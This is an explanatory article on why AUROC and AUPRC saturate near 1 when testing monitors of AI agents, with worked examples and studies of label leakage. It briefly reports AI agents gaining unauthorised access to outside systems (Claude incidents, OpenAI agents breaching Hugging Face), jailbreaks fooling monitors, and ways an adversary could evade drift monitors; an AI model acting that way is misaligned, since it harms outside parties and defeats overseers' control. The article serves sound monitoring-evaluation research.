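# Ceiling effects in AUROC and AUPRC when evaluating monitors of AI agents

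## What AUROC and AUPRC measure, and what a ceiling effect is

A monitor of AI agents is a program, usually another AI model, that reads the record of what an agent did on a task and gives it a suspicion score. The agent is a language model that works through many steps using real tools, for example to edit files, run commands or search the web. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Evaluators test a monitor on runs they know contain the misbehaviour in question (positives) and runs they know do not (negatives). They commonly summarise the results with two metrics, AUROC and AUPRC, each with a maximum of 1. If the misbehaviour in the test runs is easy to spot, good and mediocre monitors alike score at or near 1 on both metrics, which psychologists call a ceiling effect.

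AI companies monitor their own agents as well as their customers'. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), agents now do much of the companies' internal work, including safety research and model training. The worry is that a model with bad aims could use that access to do damage, for instance by sabotaging research into the risks of AI. GovAI calls the monitoring "offline" because the monitor reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. It flags what looks suspicious, and human reviewers judge the flags and choose a response.

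### From a score to an alarm

The user picks a score threshold, and every run that scores above it raises an alarm. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of positives that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that do. Precision is the share of alarms that come from positives. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are positive, and it doesn't depend on the monitor.

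Eight invented runs illustrate all of this. Three are positives, with scores of 90, 80 and 60, and five are negatives, with scores of 70, 40, 30, 20 and 10. The table lists them from most to least suspicious, and each row gives the rates that result if the user sets the threshold just below that run's score.

| Score | Run | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | positive | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
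| 80 | positive | 2/3 | 0 | 2/2 |
| 70 | negative | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 60 | positive | 3/3 | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| 40 | negative | 3/3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 30 | negative | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/6 |
| 20 | negative | 3/3 | 4/5 | 3/7 |
| 10 | negative | 3/3 | 5/5 | 3/8 |

Setting the threshold at 75 produces no false alarms but misses one positive in three. Lowering it to 50 catches every positive but also flags one harmless run. In the last row, every run is flagged, so precision equals the prevalence, 3/8.

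### AUROC and AUPRC by hand

Evaluators often do not know what threshold a user will choose, so they want one number that covers all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves down the table, and AUROC is the area under that curve. In the example, TPR is 2/3 while FPR goes from 0 to 1/5, then 1 while FPR goes from 1/5 to 1, so the area is 2/3 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5 = 0.133 + 0.8 = 0.933.

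AUROC is also the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counted as half. Three positives and five negatives make 15 pairs. The monitor ranks 14 of them correctly and one incorrectly (the positive at 60 scores below the negative at 70), so its AUROC is 14/15, or 0.933. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every score or dividing it by a thousand would not change AUROC. A monitor that scores runs at random gets 0.5.

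AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is usually computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each row with a positive. For these eight runs, that is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.917. Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.903, so careful evaluators state which method they used.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures in a common form. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and note the FPR there. Then

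AUROC = 1 − the average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × the average of (FPR ÷ share of all runs above the threshold)

Both measures thus count false positives. AUROC weights them all equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those with few runs scoring as high, so mistakes near the top of the list lower it the most. Suppose a worse monitor ranks the same eight runs, from the top, as negative, positive, positive, negative, positive, and then the other three negatives. Its AUROC is 0.733 and its average precision is 0.589. Swapping only the first two runs, or only the fourth and fifth, raises AUROC by 1/15. The upper swap raises average precision to 0.756, while the lower one raises it only to 0.639.

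Many machine-learning papers say that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are scarce. McDermott and colleagues argue that this is wrong as a general rule, and that the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. When false alarms are more harmful, as they are for a team that can only read the top of the list, it makes sense that AUPRC gives the most weight to the highest scores. When missed positives are more harmful, the evaluator should care most about positives that scored low, but AUPRC gives the least credit for improvements there. Both kinds of error can be serious when monitoring AI agents, so neither AUROC nor AUPRC is sufficient on its own.

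### What prevalence does to precision and to AUPRC

TPR is a rate within the positives and FPR a rate within the negatives, so neither depends on how many of each there are. Precision mixes the two groups:

precision = (TPR × prevalence) ÷ (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

With the threshold at 50, the eight-run monitor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.2. At the test's prevalence of 3/8, the formula gives a precision of 0.75, as in the table. If the same rates hold over 10,000 runs of which 2% are positive, the monitor flags all 200 positives and 1,960 of the 9,800 negatives. Precision drops to about 9% because positives are rarer, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

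AUPRC also depends on prevalence. For a monitor that scores at random, the FPR at any threshold equals the share of all runs above it, so the fraction inside McDermott and colleagues' formula is 1 and AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) = prevalence. Chance level is therefore 0.5 in a test set that is half positives and 0.02 in one with 2% positives. An AUPRC of 0.6 is only slightly above chance in the first set but thirty times chance in the second. The same monitor's AUPRC can also change with prevalence. If each of the five negatives above appeared 30 times, prevalence would be just under 2%, AUROC would still be 0.933, and average precision would fall from 0.917 to 0.697. Anyone comparing AUPRC values across test sets therefore has to compare the prevalences first.

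The one exception, which matters for ceiling effects, is when every positive scores higher than every negative. FPR is then 0 at every positive's score, so both formulas return 1 at any prevalence, whether the test set is balanced or only one example in a thousand is positive.

### Why the test runs are synthetic

Serious misbehaviour is too rare for evaluators to test a monitor by collecting real runs, good and bad, and checking how it scores them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.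 It covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so it does not give a rate for misbehaviour in general, but four incidents are too few for an evaluator who wants, for example, a hundred positives.

Real runs also come without labels. According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a supervisor model watched part of what employees did with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common types of false alarm, a tool summarised the rest, and one researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts a week. Almost none of the other runs have a verified label. Treating the unflagged runs as negatives would be circular, because the labels would come from the same kind of monitor that is being tested. Investigations can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first one found only three of the four incidents because it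 overlooked the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

Companies therefore create their own positive examples. According to GovAI, both Anthropic and OpenAI test their offline monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitor flags them. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on its offline monitoring.

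Anthropic's February figures come from such a test. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic runs built around what Anthropic calls subtle attacks, all 37 runs in a set from the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic calls simple, 98% of 46 runs from outside researchers, and all five real runs that staff had edited by hand. These are all true-positive rates, and a supervisor that flagged every run would have scored 100% on all four sets. Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate with these results, so outsiders cannot calculate precision, AUROC or AUPRC.

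GovAI's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack survives the later filters and reaches a person. In February, Anthropic had tested the supervisor but not the filter behind it. If that filter wrongly discarded one in five true alarms (an invented figure), a 91% catch rate would drop to 73% by the time the alarms reached a person. This gap in testing seems to have lasted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a September paper also largely from GovAI, cites Anthropic's own statement that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates filters without checking the effect on recall.

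GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline passes to human reviewers, the share of those that the reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It adds that the figures for synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. This is hard to check because there are hardly any real attacks to compare them with, which is also why synthetic attacks are needed.

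### The ceiling effect

According to GovAI, OpenAI offered a different kind of evidence, that its monitor flags every transcript that human employees had independently flagged. GovAI argues that this tells us little if employees catch only the obvious cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 runs contain serious misbehaviour, employees notice the 10 most blatant, and the monitor flags those 10 and 5 more. The monitor catches all 10 of the employees' cases, but its true-positive rate is only 15 out of 50, or 30%. A monitor that caught 45 of the 50, including those 10, would get the same perfect result on this test, because the test leaves out the 40 cases that employees missed.

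School testing has the same problem. If a class of fourteen-year-olds takes a test of twenty sums like 7 + 5, nearly everyone will score 19 or 20. The scores accurately show that these pupils can add small numbers, but they don't help identify who is ready for algebra, and the difference between a 19 and a 20 is just a careless mistake. A pupil who scores 20 and learns a great deal over the next year will score 20 again, so the test won't show the improvement. The same test might separate six-year-olds by ability very well, so a ceiling effect depends on both the test and the group taking it. It occurs when the test is so easy for the group that stronger and weaker members all score near the maximum.

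Monitors are like pupils taking an arithmetic test, and the test runs are the sums. Language models have improved quickly, so test runs that separated monitors well two years ago may give current monitors similar scores near the maximum.

Suppose an evaluator tests her monitor on 100 misbehaving and 100 ordinary simulated runs, and every misbehaving run scores above every ordinary one. All 10,000 pairs of one misbehaving and one ordinary run are in the right order, so AUROC is 1. All 100 misbehaving runs come before the first ordinary run in the ranking, so precision is 1 at each of them and AUPRC is also 1, compared with a chance level of 0.5. A threshold between the two groups would have caught every misbehaving run with no false alarms.

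If the labels are correct, she has shown that the monitor ranks these 200 runs perfectly.

The perfect score does not show that her test can compare monitors. The test may be hard and her monitor excellent, in which case a weaker monitor would have made mistakes. Or the positives may differ so much from the negatives that almost any method, even a word count, would have ranked them correctly. AUROC and AUPRC are 1 in both cases, so she has to try something other than her monitor on the same test to find out which case she is in.

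She has never seen the runs the monitor will face in use, and 100 positives put only a loose limit on how often it would miss misbehaviour, even in new runs of the same kind. Real misbehaviour may not be of the same kind, since the agents in her simulation may have misbehaved clumsily where a real one would try to hide. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. It found that basic jailbreaks (inputs written to talk a model out of its instructions) reliably fooled the monitors, even after a warning about the attack. A monitor can also miss misbehaviour because it never receives the run. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic. Yet in July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during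 cybersecurity evaluations on which OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running.

Her monitor may be excellent, but a merely adequate one could also have scored 1, so she cannot yet tell which she has.

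## How separation between the classes pushes both scores to 1

AUROC and AUPRC both reach 1 when every positive scores higher than every negative. Otherwise, both depend on how much the two sets of scores overlap. A simple model of this overlap shows how little either metric can still rise once misbehaviour is easy to spot. It also shows how an evaluator who simulates her test runs can determine the result before any monitor reads them.

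### Two bell curves

*Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) uses people's heights to explain the binormal model, in which the scores of each class follow a normal distribution. Women average 164.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, men average 178.4 cm with a standard deviation of 7.6 cm, and heights in both groups are roughly normally distributed. A classifier that guesses a person's sex from height alone has an AUROC of 0.906, which means that a random man is taller than a random woman about nine times in ten. The same model can describe a monitor's suspicion scores, with the positives as the men and the negatives as the women.

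The model is simplest when both groups have the same spread. Measure the scores in standard deviations, and put the mean of the negatives at 0 and the mean of the positives at d, the class separation. Now draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal. Its mean is d and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The monitor ranks the pair correctly whenever the difference is above 0, which gives

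AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. With d = 2, for example, d/√2 is 1.414 and Φ(1.414) is 0.921.

Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, derive the whole ROC curve from the same assumptions:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the mean of the negatives, and a fraction Φ(d − 2.326) of the positives lies above it.

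The evaluator can calculate precision in the same way after choosing a prevalence and a recall. Suppose 2% of runs are positive and the monitor must catch 95% of them. The threshold must then be 1.645 standard deviations below the mean score of the positives. When d = 3, the threshold is 1.355, and 8.8% of negatives score above it. Out of 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 190 of the 200 positives and about 860 negatives, so its precision is 0.18. AUPRC is the average of precision over every level of recall. It has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. The table lists all four measures for separations from 1 to 5.

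| d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Precision at 95% recall, 2% prevalence | AUPRC, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

AUROC rises less with each further increase in d. Going from d = 1 to d = 2 adds 0.16, while going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.002. The step from 4 to 5 still matters to a user who tolerates 1% false alarms, because the share of positives that the monitor misses falls from about 5% to 0.4%. On a test with 100 positives and 100 negatives, a monitor with d = 4 misorders about 23 of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs on average, and a monitor with d = 5 misorders about 2.

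Inverting the formula gives d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.91 requires an extra separation of 0.08, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 requires 0.39. An improvement of 0.01 may therefore reflect nearly five times as much added separation in the second case as in the first.

Since d is the distance between the class means divided by the spread of scores within each class, it grows when the means move apart or the spread shrinks. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that both changes reduce the overlap between the classes. The spread is easy to overlook in a simulation. Suppose positives score 10 points higher than negatives on average, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 5. Then d is 2 and AUROC is 0.921. If the simulator produces all its runs from a few templates, so that scores vary half as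 much, d rises to 4 and AUROC to 0.998, although the misbehaviour looks no more suspicious than before.

The two groups rarely have exactly the same spread. When the spreads differ, AUROC is Φ of the gap between the means divided by √(s₀² + s₁²), where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the negatives and the positives. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the matching ROC curve. Together, the two formulas show that the same high AUROC can go with very different TPRs at a low FPR. At an AUROC of 0.983, the TPR at 1% FPR is 0.75 if the spreads are equal, 0.54 if the negatives have twice the standard deviation of the positives, and 0.89 if the positives have twice that of the negatives. The negatives seem likelier to have the larger spread at a company whose agents do many kinds of legitimate work.

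Evaluators should treat the table as an illustration and not use it to convert one metric into another. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, warns that the binormal model is theoretical and that real data do not follow it, especially in small samples. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the model applies if some order-preserving change of scale makes both groups normal, even if the raw scores are not. But no such change can do that for a monitor that gives half of all ordinary runs a score of exactly 0.

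### AUPRC when positives are rare

At 2% prevalence, AUPRC needs a larger separation than AUROC to get close to 1. A separation of d = 3 gives an AUROC of 0.983 but an AUPRC of only 0.76, and raising d from 4 to 5 hardly changes AUROC but adds about 0.05 to AUPRC. With one positive in a thousand, AUPRC needs even more separation, because negatives are so numerous that even a tiny FPR produces many false alarms for each true one. A monitor with d = 4 then has an AUROC of 0.998 but an AUPRC of about 0.77.

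A balanced test set doesn't leave this extra room. Beam found that AUROC and AUPRC are nearly equal in the binormal model when half the cases are positive. For example, both are 0.92 at d = 2. On a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative runs, the two metrics will therefore reach the ceiling together.

She can convert her results to a lower prevalence, and *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to predict the whole curve at one class ratio from the curve at another. Going from a balanced test to 2% prevalence, for example, multiplies the number of false alarms per true alarm by 49. But if every positive scores higher than every negative, there are no false alarms to multiply, and AUPRC stays at 1.

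Some people who prefer AUPRC for rare positives cite this lag and say that AUROC looks misleadingly high on such data. McDermott and colleagues reply that a metric for choosing between models should reward the right improvements, and that how high its values look is irrelevant. AUPRC puts extra weight on mistakes near the top of the list. At a positive with 1% of runs above it, the FPR counts 50 times as heavily as at a positive in the middle of the list. Prevalence is the same for every monitor tested on the same runs, so it is not a reason to want that weighting.

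McDermott and colleagues also found that the weighting can favour one group of cases over another. They simulated two groups of 200 cases, with 5% positives in one and 1% in the other, and started with an AUROC of about 0.85. They then corrected 50 ranking mistakes one at a time, each time choosing the correction that most raised the chosen metric. Choosing by AUROC improved the two groups about equally, while choosing by AUPRC mostly improved the group with more positives. In a more realistic version, they shuffled the scores slightly at random and kept the best of 15 shuffles in each round. Choosing by AUPRC then made the ranking within the group with fewer positives worse. Experiments on four public datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalence and showed the expected bias where prevalence differed more. If a company runs both coding and customer-service agents, and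 the coding agents misbehave more often, selecting monitors by AUPRC could likewise favour those that do well on coding runs.

The belief that AUPRC is better for rare positives has little support in the literature. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state it. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

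Their argument doesn't account for sampling noise, which matters near the ceiling because only a few misordered pairs remain to distinguish one monitor from another. Beam compared this noise in the two metrics by simulating tests with 10,000 cases at prevalences from 1% to 50%, drawing 10,000 samples for each of four models with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. For every setting, Beam converted the range that contained 95% of the AUPRC values to the AUROC scale, so that the two metrics' uncertainty could be compared directly. AUROC was more precise for the three weaker models at every prevalence, usually by about 10%. AUPRC was more precise only for the strongest model, and only when 20% of cases or fewer were positive. The pattern was essentially the same with 1,000 and with 100,000 cases.

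Those results assume normally distributed scores. Beam also used real scores, which were far from normal, from a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When Beam raised the scores of the positives in small steps, AUPRC again rose slowly at first and faster as AUROC improved, so this pattern does not seem to be an artefact of assuming normal scores.

AUPRC thus has a modest advantage for comparing strong monitors on a test with few positives, and is worth reporting beside AUROC, as McDermott and colleagues also accept. But when the classes do not overlap, AUPRC is also 1, so it cannot show which monitor is better.

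### A limit for scores of any shape

The total variation distance, T, measures how much two distributions overlap without assuming that they are bell curves. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. Suppose 85% of positives but only 10% of negatives score above 70. The difference for that set of scores is 0.75, so T is at least 0.75. T is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

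Every alarm threshold picks out a set of scores, those above it. TPR is the probability of that set among positives and FPR its probability among negatives, so TPR − FPR can never exceed T. The ROC curve therefore has to stay on or below the line TPR = FPR + T, and TPR cannot exceed 1 either. On a plot one unit wide and one unit high, these limits rule out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − T. What remains is the largest possible area under the curve:

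AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − T)²/2 = 1/2 + T − T²/2

With T = 0.5, AUROC can be at most 0.875. With T = 0.9, it can be as high as 0.995.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved this bound for detectors of machine-written text, and *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) uses it for images. Researchers in this area worry that T will shrink. As language models learn to write more like people, the two distributions converge and the best possible detector's AUROC drops towards 0.5. Evaluators who simulate misbehaviour have the opposite problem, because their T is so close to 1 that the bound hardly limits a monitor's score.

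The bound also applies to the runs themselves. A monitor's alarm picks out a set of runs, so its scores may separate the two classes less than the raw runs do, but never more. If T is the total variation distance between misbehaving and ordinary runs in their raw form, no monitor that reads them can have an AUROC above 1/2 + T − T²/2.

The best possible monitor does not always reach the bound. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the bound as the best possible detector's score, but the two are equal only in special cases, such as one that *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* constructs. For two normal distributions of equal spread with d = 2, T is 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.683 and the bound is 0.950, but no detector can score above 0.921.

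The best monitor's AUROC also has a lower limit. At some point on its ROC curve, the TPR exceeds the FPR by T, and an optimal detector's curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Joining that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives an area of 1/2 + T/2, so the AUROC is at least that high. When T is 0.95, the best AUROC is therefore between 0.975 and 0.999. A test with a T that high always permits a near-perfect detector, though that detector may not be simple.

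Long runs make a high T more likely. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that T approaches 1 exponentially fast as a detector collects more independent samples from the same source. Suppose a single step of an agent's run differs between the classes by only d = 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. The average over 100 independent steps has the same gap between the means but a tenth of the standard deviation, so d rises to 5 and AUROC to 0.9998. Steps in a real run are not independent, which slows the effect. But if a simulator uses a slightly different prompt for its misbehaving agents, a faint difference in style may recur at every step and make the whole run easy to classify, even when each step is hard to classify alone.

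*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that arguments from this bound treat each class as a single, known distribution. That description fits a simulation well, because the same person has specified both classes, but it doesn't fit human writing or the ordinary work of agents across many teams and tasks.

### How a simulator's author chooses the score

A researcher who simulates misbehaviour has to choose how different the misbehaving runs will be, and in a purely numerical simulation that choice can be a single number. Suppose she draws a reading for every agent from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then adds 4 to the readings of the agents that misbehave. A monitor that uses those readings as its scores has an expected AUROC of Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, which she could calculate before running any code. If she had added 1 instead, the expected AUROC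 would be about 0.76. Neither score is evidence about how large a change real misbehaviour causes.

The choice of how far apart to set the classes is less visible when a language model writes the runs. Telling the model to sabotage a task openly or subtly changes the gap between the classes, as the added number does. Using ordinary runs with nothing suspicious in them as negatives also widens the gap.

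*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) provides an example with enough published detail to check. It proposes a system that financial institutions could use to oversee their AI agents. One part of the system monitors each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converts the reasoning from each run into a vector of length 1. The agent's baseline is the average vector over a set of validation runs. The monitor averages the vectors from the agent's 100 most recent runs and measures drift as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this average and the baseline. Drift is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases.

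Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor scores a batch of runs from one agent, so the positives and negatives in their test are agents rather than single runs. An agent whose score exceeds the drift threshold goes to a human reviewer, and one whose score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold goes offline immediately. For the agents that could do the most harm, they set the threshold so that an unchanged agent should exceed it 5% of the time.

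Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents without using a language model, by drawing random vectors around a direction assigned to each agent. For seven of the agents, they then shifted the vectors by adding a component of size 0.60 at right angles to the original direction, which they acknowledge is a large displacement. Drift was between roughly 0.6 and 0.9 times the threshold for the ten unaltered agents, and between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold for the seven altered ones. The altered agent had more drift in all 70 pairs of an altered and an unaltered agent, so AUROC and AUPRC were both 1.

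Many monitors with larger errors would also have scored 1 on both metrics. For example, if a monitor's drift readings were wrong by a factor of up to 1.9 in either direction, the highest unaltered agent could rise from 0.9 to 1.71 and the lowest altered agent could fall from 3.3 to 1.74, but every altered agent would still rank above every unaltered one. A monitor with errors that large would be of little use for detecting moderate drift, yet it would get the same scores on this test as the accurate one.

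The same monitor could have had an imperfect score if Narayanan and Nagaraj had chosen a smaller shift. For modest angles, drift grows roughly with the square of the displacement, so halving the shift would leave about a quarter of the extra drift. By a rough estimate from the published ratios, the weakest altered agent's drift would then have been about 1.4 times the threshold. With a quarter of the original shift, its drift would have been within the range of the unaltered agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj present no evidence of how far the reasoning of real agents shifts when they go wrong.

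Narayanan and Nagaraj also used the simulation to compare two ways of setting the threshold. They found that a common one, which splits the validation runs into halves and measures the drift between them, would flag unaltered agents in the highest-risk class about 90% of the time. The size of the shift does not affect this finding, because it concerns only unaltered agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that an adversary who knows the baseline could keep drift below the threshold while making the agent do harm, a case that none of the seven altered agents represents.

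### When identical inputs carry different labels

Some tests have a ceiling below 1. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (Deng, 2026) studies datasets in which two identical inputs have different labels. A deterministic detector gives both inputs the same score, and AUROC counts a tie between a positive and a negative as only half a correct ranking.

Suppose a monitor sees which command an agent ran but not whether the agent had permission. The agent deletes a backup in ten runs, eight of them unauthorised, and copies a file in another ten, three of them unauthorised. The 11 unauthorised runs are positives and the other 9 are negatives, which gives 99 positive-negative pairs. The monitor must give every deletion one score and every copy another, so it ties 8 × 2 = 16 pairs among the deletions and 3 × 7 = 21 among the copies. AUROC counts each tie as half a correct pair, so the 37 ties add 18.5.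 If the monitor ranks deletions above copies, it orders 8 × 7 = 56 pairs correctly and 3 × 2 = 6 incorrectly. Its AUROC is (56 + 18.5)/99 = 0.753, and no monitor with the same information can do better.

Deng proves that the same procedure gives the ceiling for any dataset. It groups identical inputs, ranks the groups by their share of positives, and computes the AUROC of that ranking. Swapping two neighbouring groups that are out of this order never lowers AUROC, so repeated swaps reach the maximum. This ceiling is exact for the sample, whereas the total variation bound can be loose. In the example, deletions make up 8/11 of the positives and 2/9 of the negatives, so T is 0.505 and the bound is 0.877, above the true ceiling of 0.753.

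No monitor can score above 0.753 on these records. A higher score would require a log that includes permissions. An evaluator who did not compute this ceiling might think a monitor that scored 0.753 was mediocre and spend months trying to improve it, instead of adding permissions to the log.

Deng checked all 690 datasets in OddBench, a public benchmark for detecting anomalies in tables of data. In 147 of them, identical rows had conflicting labels. The conflicts usually involved few rows, and the ceiling was below 0.99 in only 29 datasets, below 0.95 in 17 and below 0.90 in 7.

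Repeated rows also distort AUROC, which matters for simulated runs produced from templates. An easy scenario that appears 50 times carries 50 times the weight of a scenario that appears once. Deng recalculated AUROC for four standard detectors, counting each distinct combination of row and label only once. The result moved by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 datasets, depending on the detector, and the best detector changed on 30. Deng does not claim that the new figure is always right, since some repetitions reflect how often something really happens. In a simulation, though, the number of copies is usually another choice made by the simulation's author.

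The method detects only exact matches, and two long agent transcripts are almost never identical, so it suits monitors that read short logs or a few summary features. It also needs the test labels, and Deng claims no equivalent ceiling for average precision. The evaluator whose monitor ranked all 200 runs perfectly can rule out identical runs with opposite labels without using the method, because a single such pair would have kept her AUROC below 1.

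## Checking whether simple features already give the labels away

The evaluator whose monitor ranked all 200 runs perfectly needs to check whether a much cruder method would have done as well. The easiest way is to score the same runs with classifiers that cannot understand misbehaviour, such as one that only counts words. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, call the AUROC of such a classifier a floor.

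### Computing the floors

Some baselines require no training. For example, the evaluator can use the length of each run as its suspicion score and compute AUROC as she would for a monitor. If misbehaving runs tend to be shorter than other runs, the AUROC will be below 0.5. Run length predicts the labels as well with an AUROC of 0.1 as with 0.9, so she should report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC.

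To get other floors, she trains a small classifier on one kind of feature at a time. A word-count classifier, often called bag-of-words, is a logistic regression on how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs in a run. A metadata classifier uses only facts that exist before the agent starts, such as the difficulty of the task or the tools on offer. If the monitor scores single steps or unfinished runs, she should also try the position in the run, because a simulated agent may always misbehave near the end. She should count position in steps from the start, because a checkpoint such as "halfway through" depends on the final length of the run, which nobody knows while the agent is still working (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*).

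No classifier should score a run that it trained on. The usual solution is five-fold cross-validation. The evaluator divides the tasks into five groups, trains a classifier on the runs from four, scores the runs in the fifth, and repeats this until every run has a score.

Even a useless feature rarely scores exactly 0.5 on a finite test, so an evaluator also needs to know how high the floor (the AUROC that simple features reach) can get by luck. To find out, she shuffles the labels among the runs, which breaks any real link between features and labels, and repeats the whole procedure, including the training. Debsarkar and Nahata do this 1,000 times and compare the real floor with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. For a fixed feature such as length, with P positives, N negatives and no ties, the shuffled AUROCs average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of √((P + N + 1) ÷ (12 × P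 × N)). With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.041, and about 5% of shuffles exceed 0.57. With 10 of each, it is 0.132, and about 5% exceed 0.72. A floor of 0.70 is therefore strong evidence of a leak in the larger test but could easily be luck in the smaller one.

The floors and their shuffled-label scores should appear in the same table as the monitor's score, in the same metric. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) shows why, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In one set of 731 agent steps, 525 are unsafe, so a rule that calls every step unsafe has an F1 of 0.836, although its AUROC is 0.5. A published safety model scored an F1 of 0.902 on the same steps, only 0.066 higher than that rule.

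### Word counts against 24 monitors

Debsarkar and Nahata studied a dataset from AI control, the study of how to use a capable model safely even if it tries to do harm. Researchers use the dataset to test monitors that read a program and judge whether it contains a backdoor, meaning code that passes the tests but gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. Competitive programmers wrote the honest programs, and language models released by early 2025 wrote the backdoored ones. The standard test set has 1,375 programs, of which 172 count as backdoored.

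A word-count classifier that never ran the code and did not see the comments had an AUROC of 0.806, while the 95th percentile of AUROCs with shuffled labels was 0.541. Debsarkar and Nahata compared the classifier with published scores for 24 open-weight models prompted to act as monitors. The models' median score was 0.610, and only four beat the classifier, all with at least 24 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it was trained on the benchmark's own training set. But the training and test backdoors came from different models or model variants, so the classifier had not just memorised the patterns of a single source.

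The classifier also seemed to respond to something other than sabotage. In a separate comparison, Debsarkar and Nahata paired honest and backdoored programs for the same problem. Word counts were enough to identify the backdoored program in 93.5% of pairs when the backdoor worked and in 87.9% when it never triggered.

The metadata classifier used only the difficulty of each problem, the number of tests and the length of the problem statement, not the program itself, yet it had an AUROC of 0.766 and beat 20 of the 24 monitors. It could do this because the test set was built from 892 problems for which a model had attempted a backdoor. For the 720 where the attempt failed, the test set used the human solution as an honest example instead. Backdoors succeed more often when a problem has few tests, so the label partly reflects how hard each problem was to attack. The backdoored programs belong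 to problems with 21 tests on average, and the honest ones to problems with 39.

Code length alone scored 0.473 on this test set, which is about chance. An evaluator who checked only code length would have missed both leaks.

Tests of agents can leak labels in the same way. LinuxArena is a benchmark of agents that work on live software systems. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 176 attack runs and 400 honest runs from its public sample and found that the average length of the agent's shell commands separated the two with an AUROC of 0.910, with shorter commands in the attack runs. Outside agent monitoring, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts on toxic-text and jailbreak detection data.

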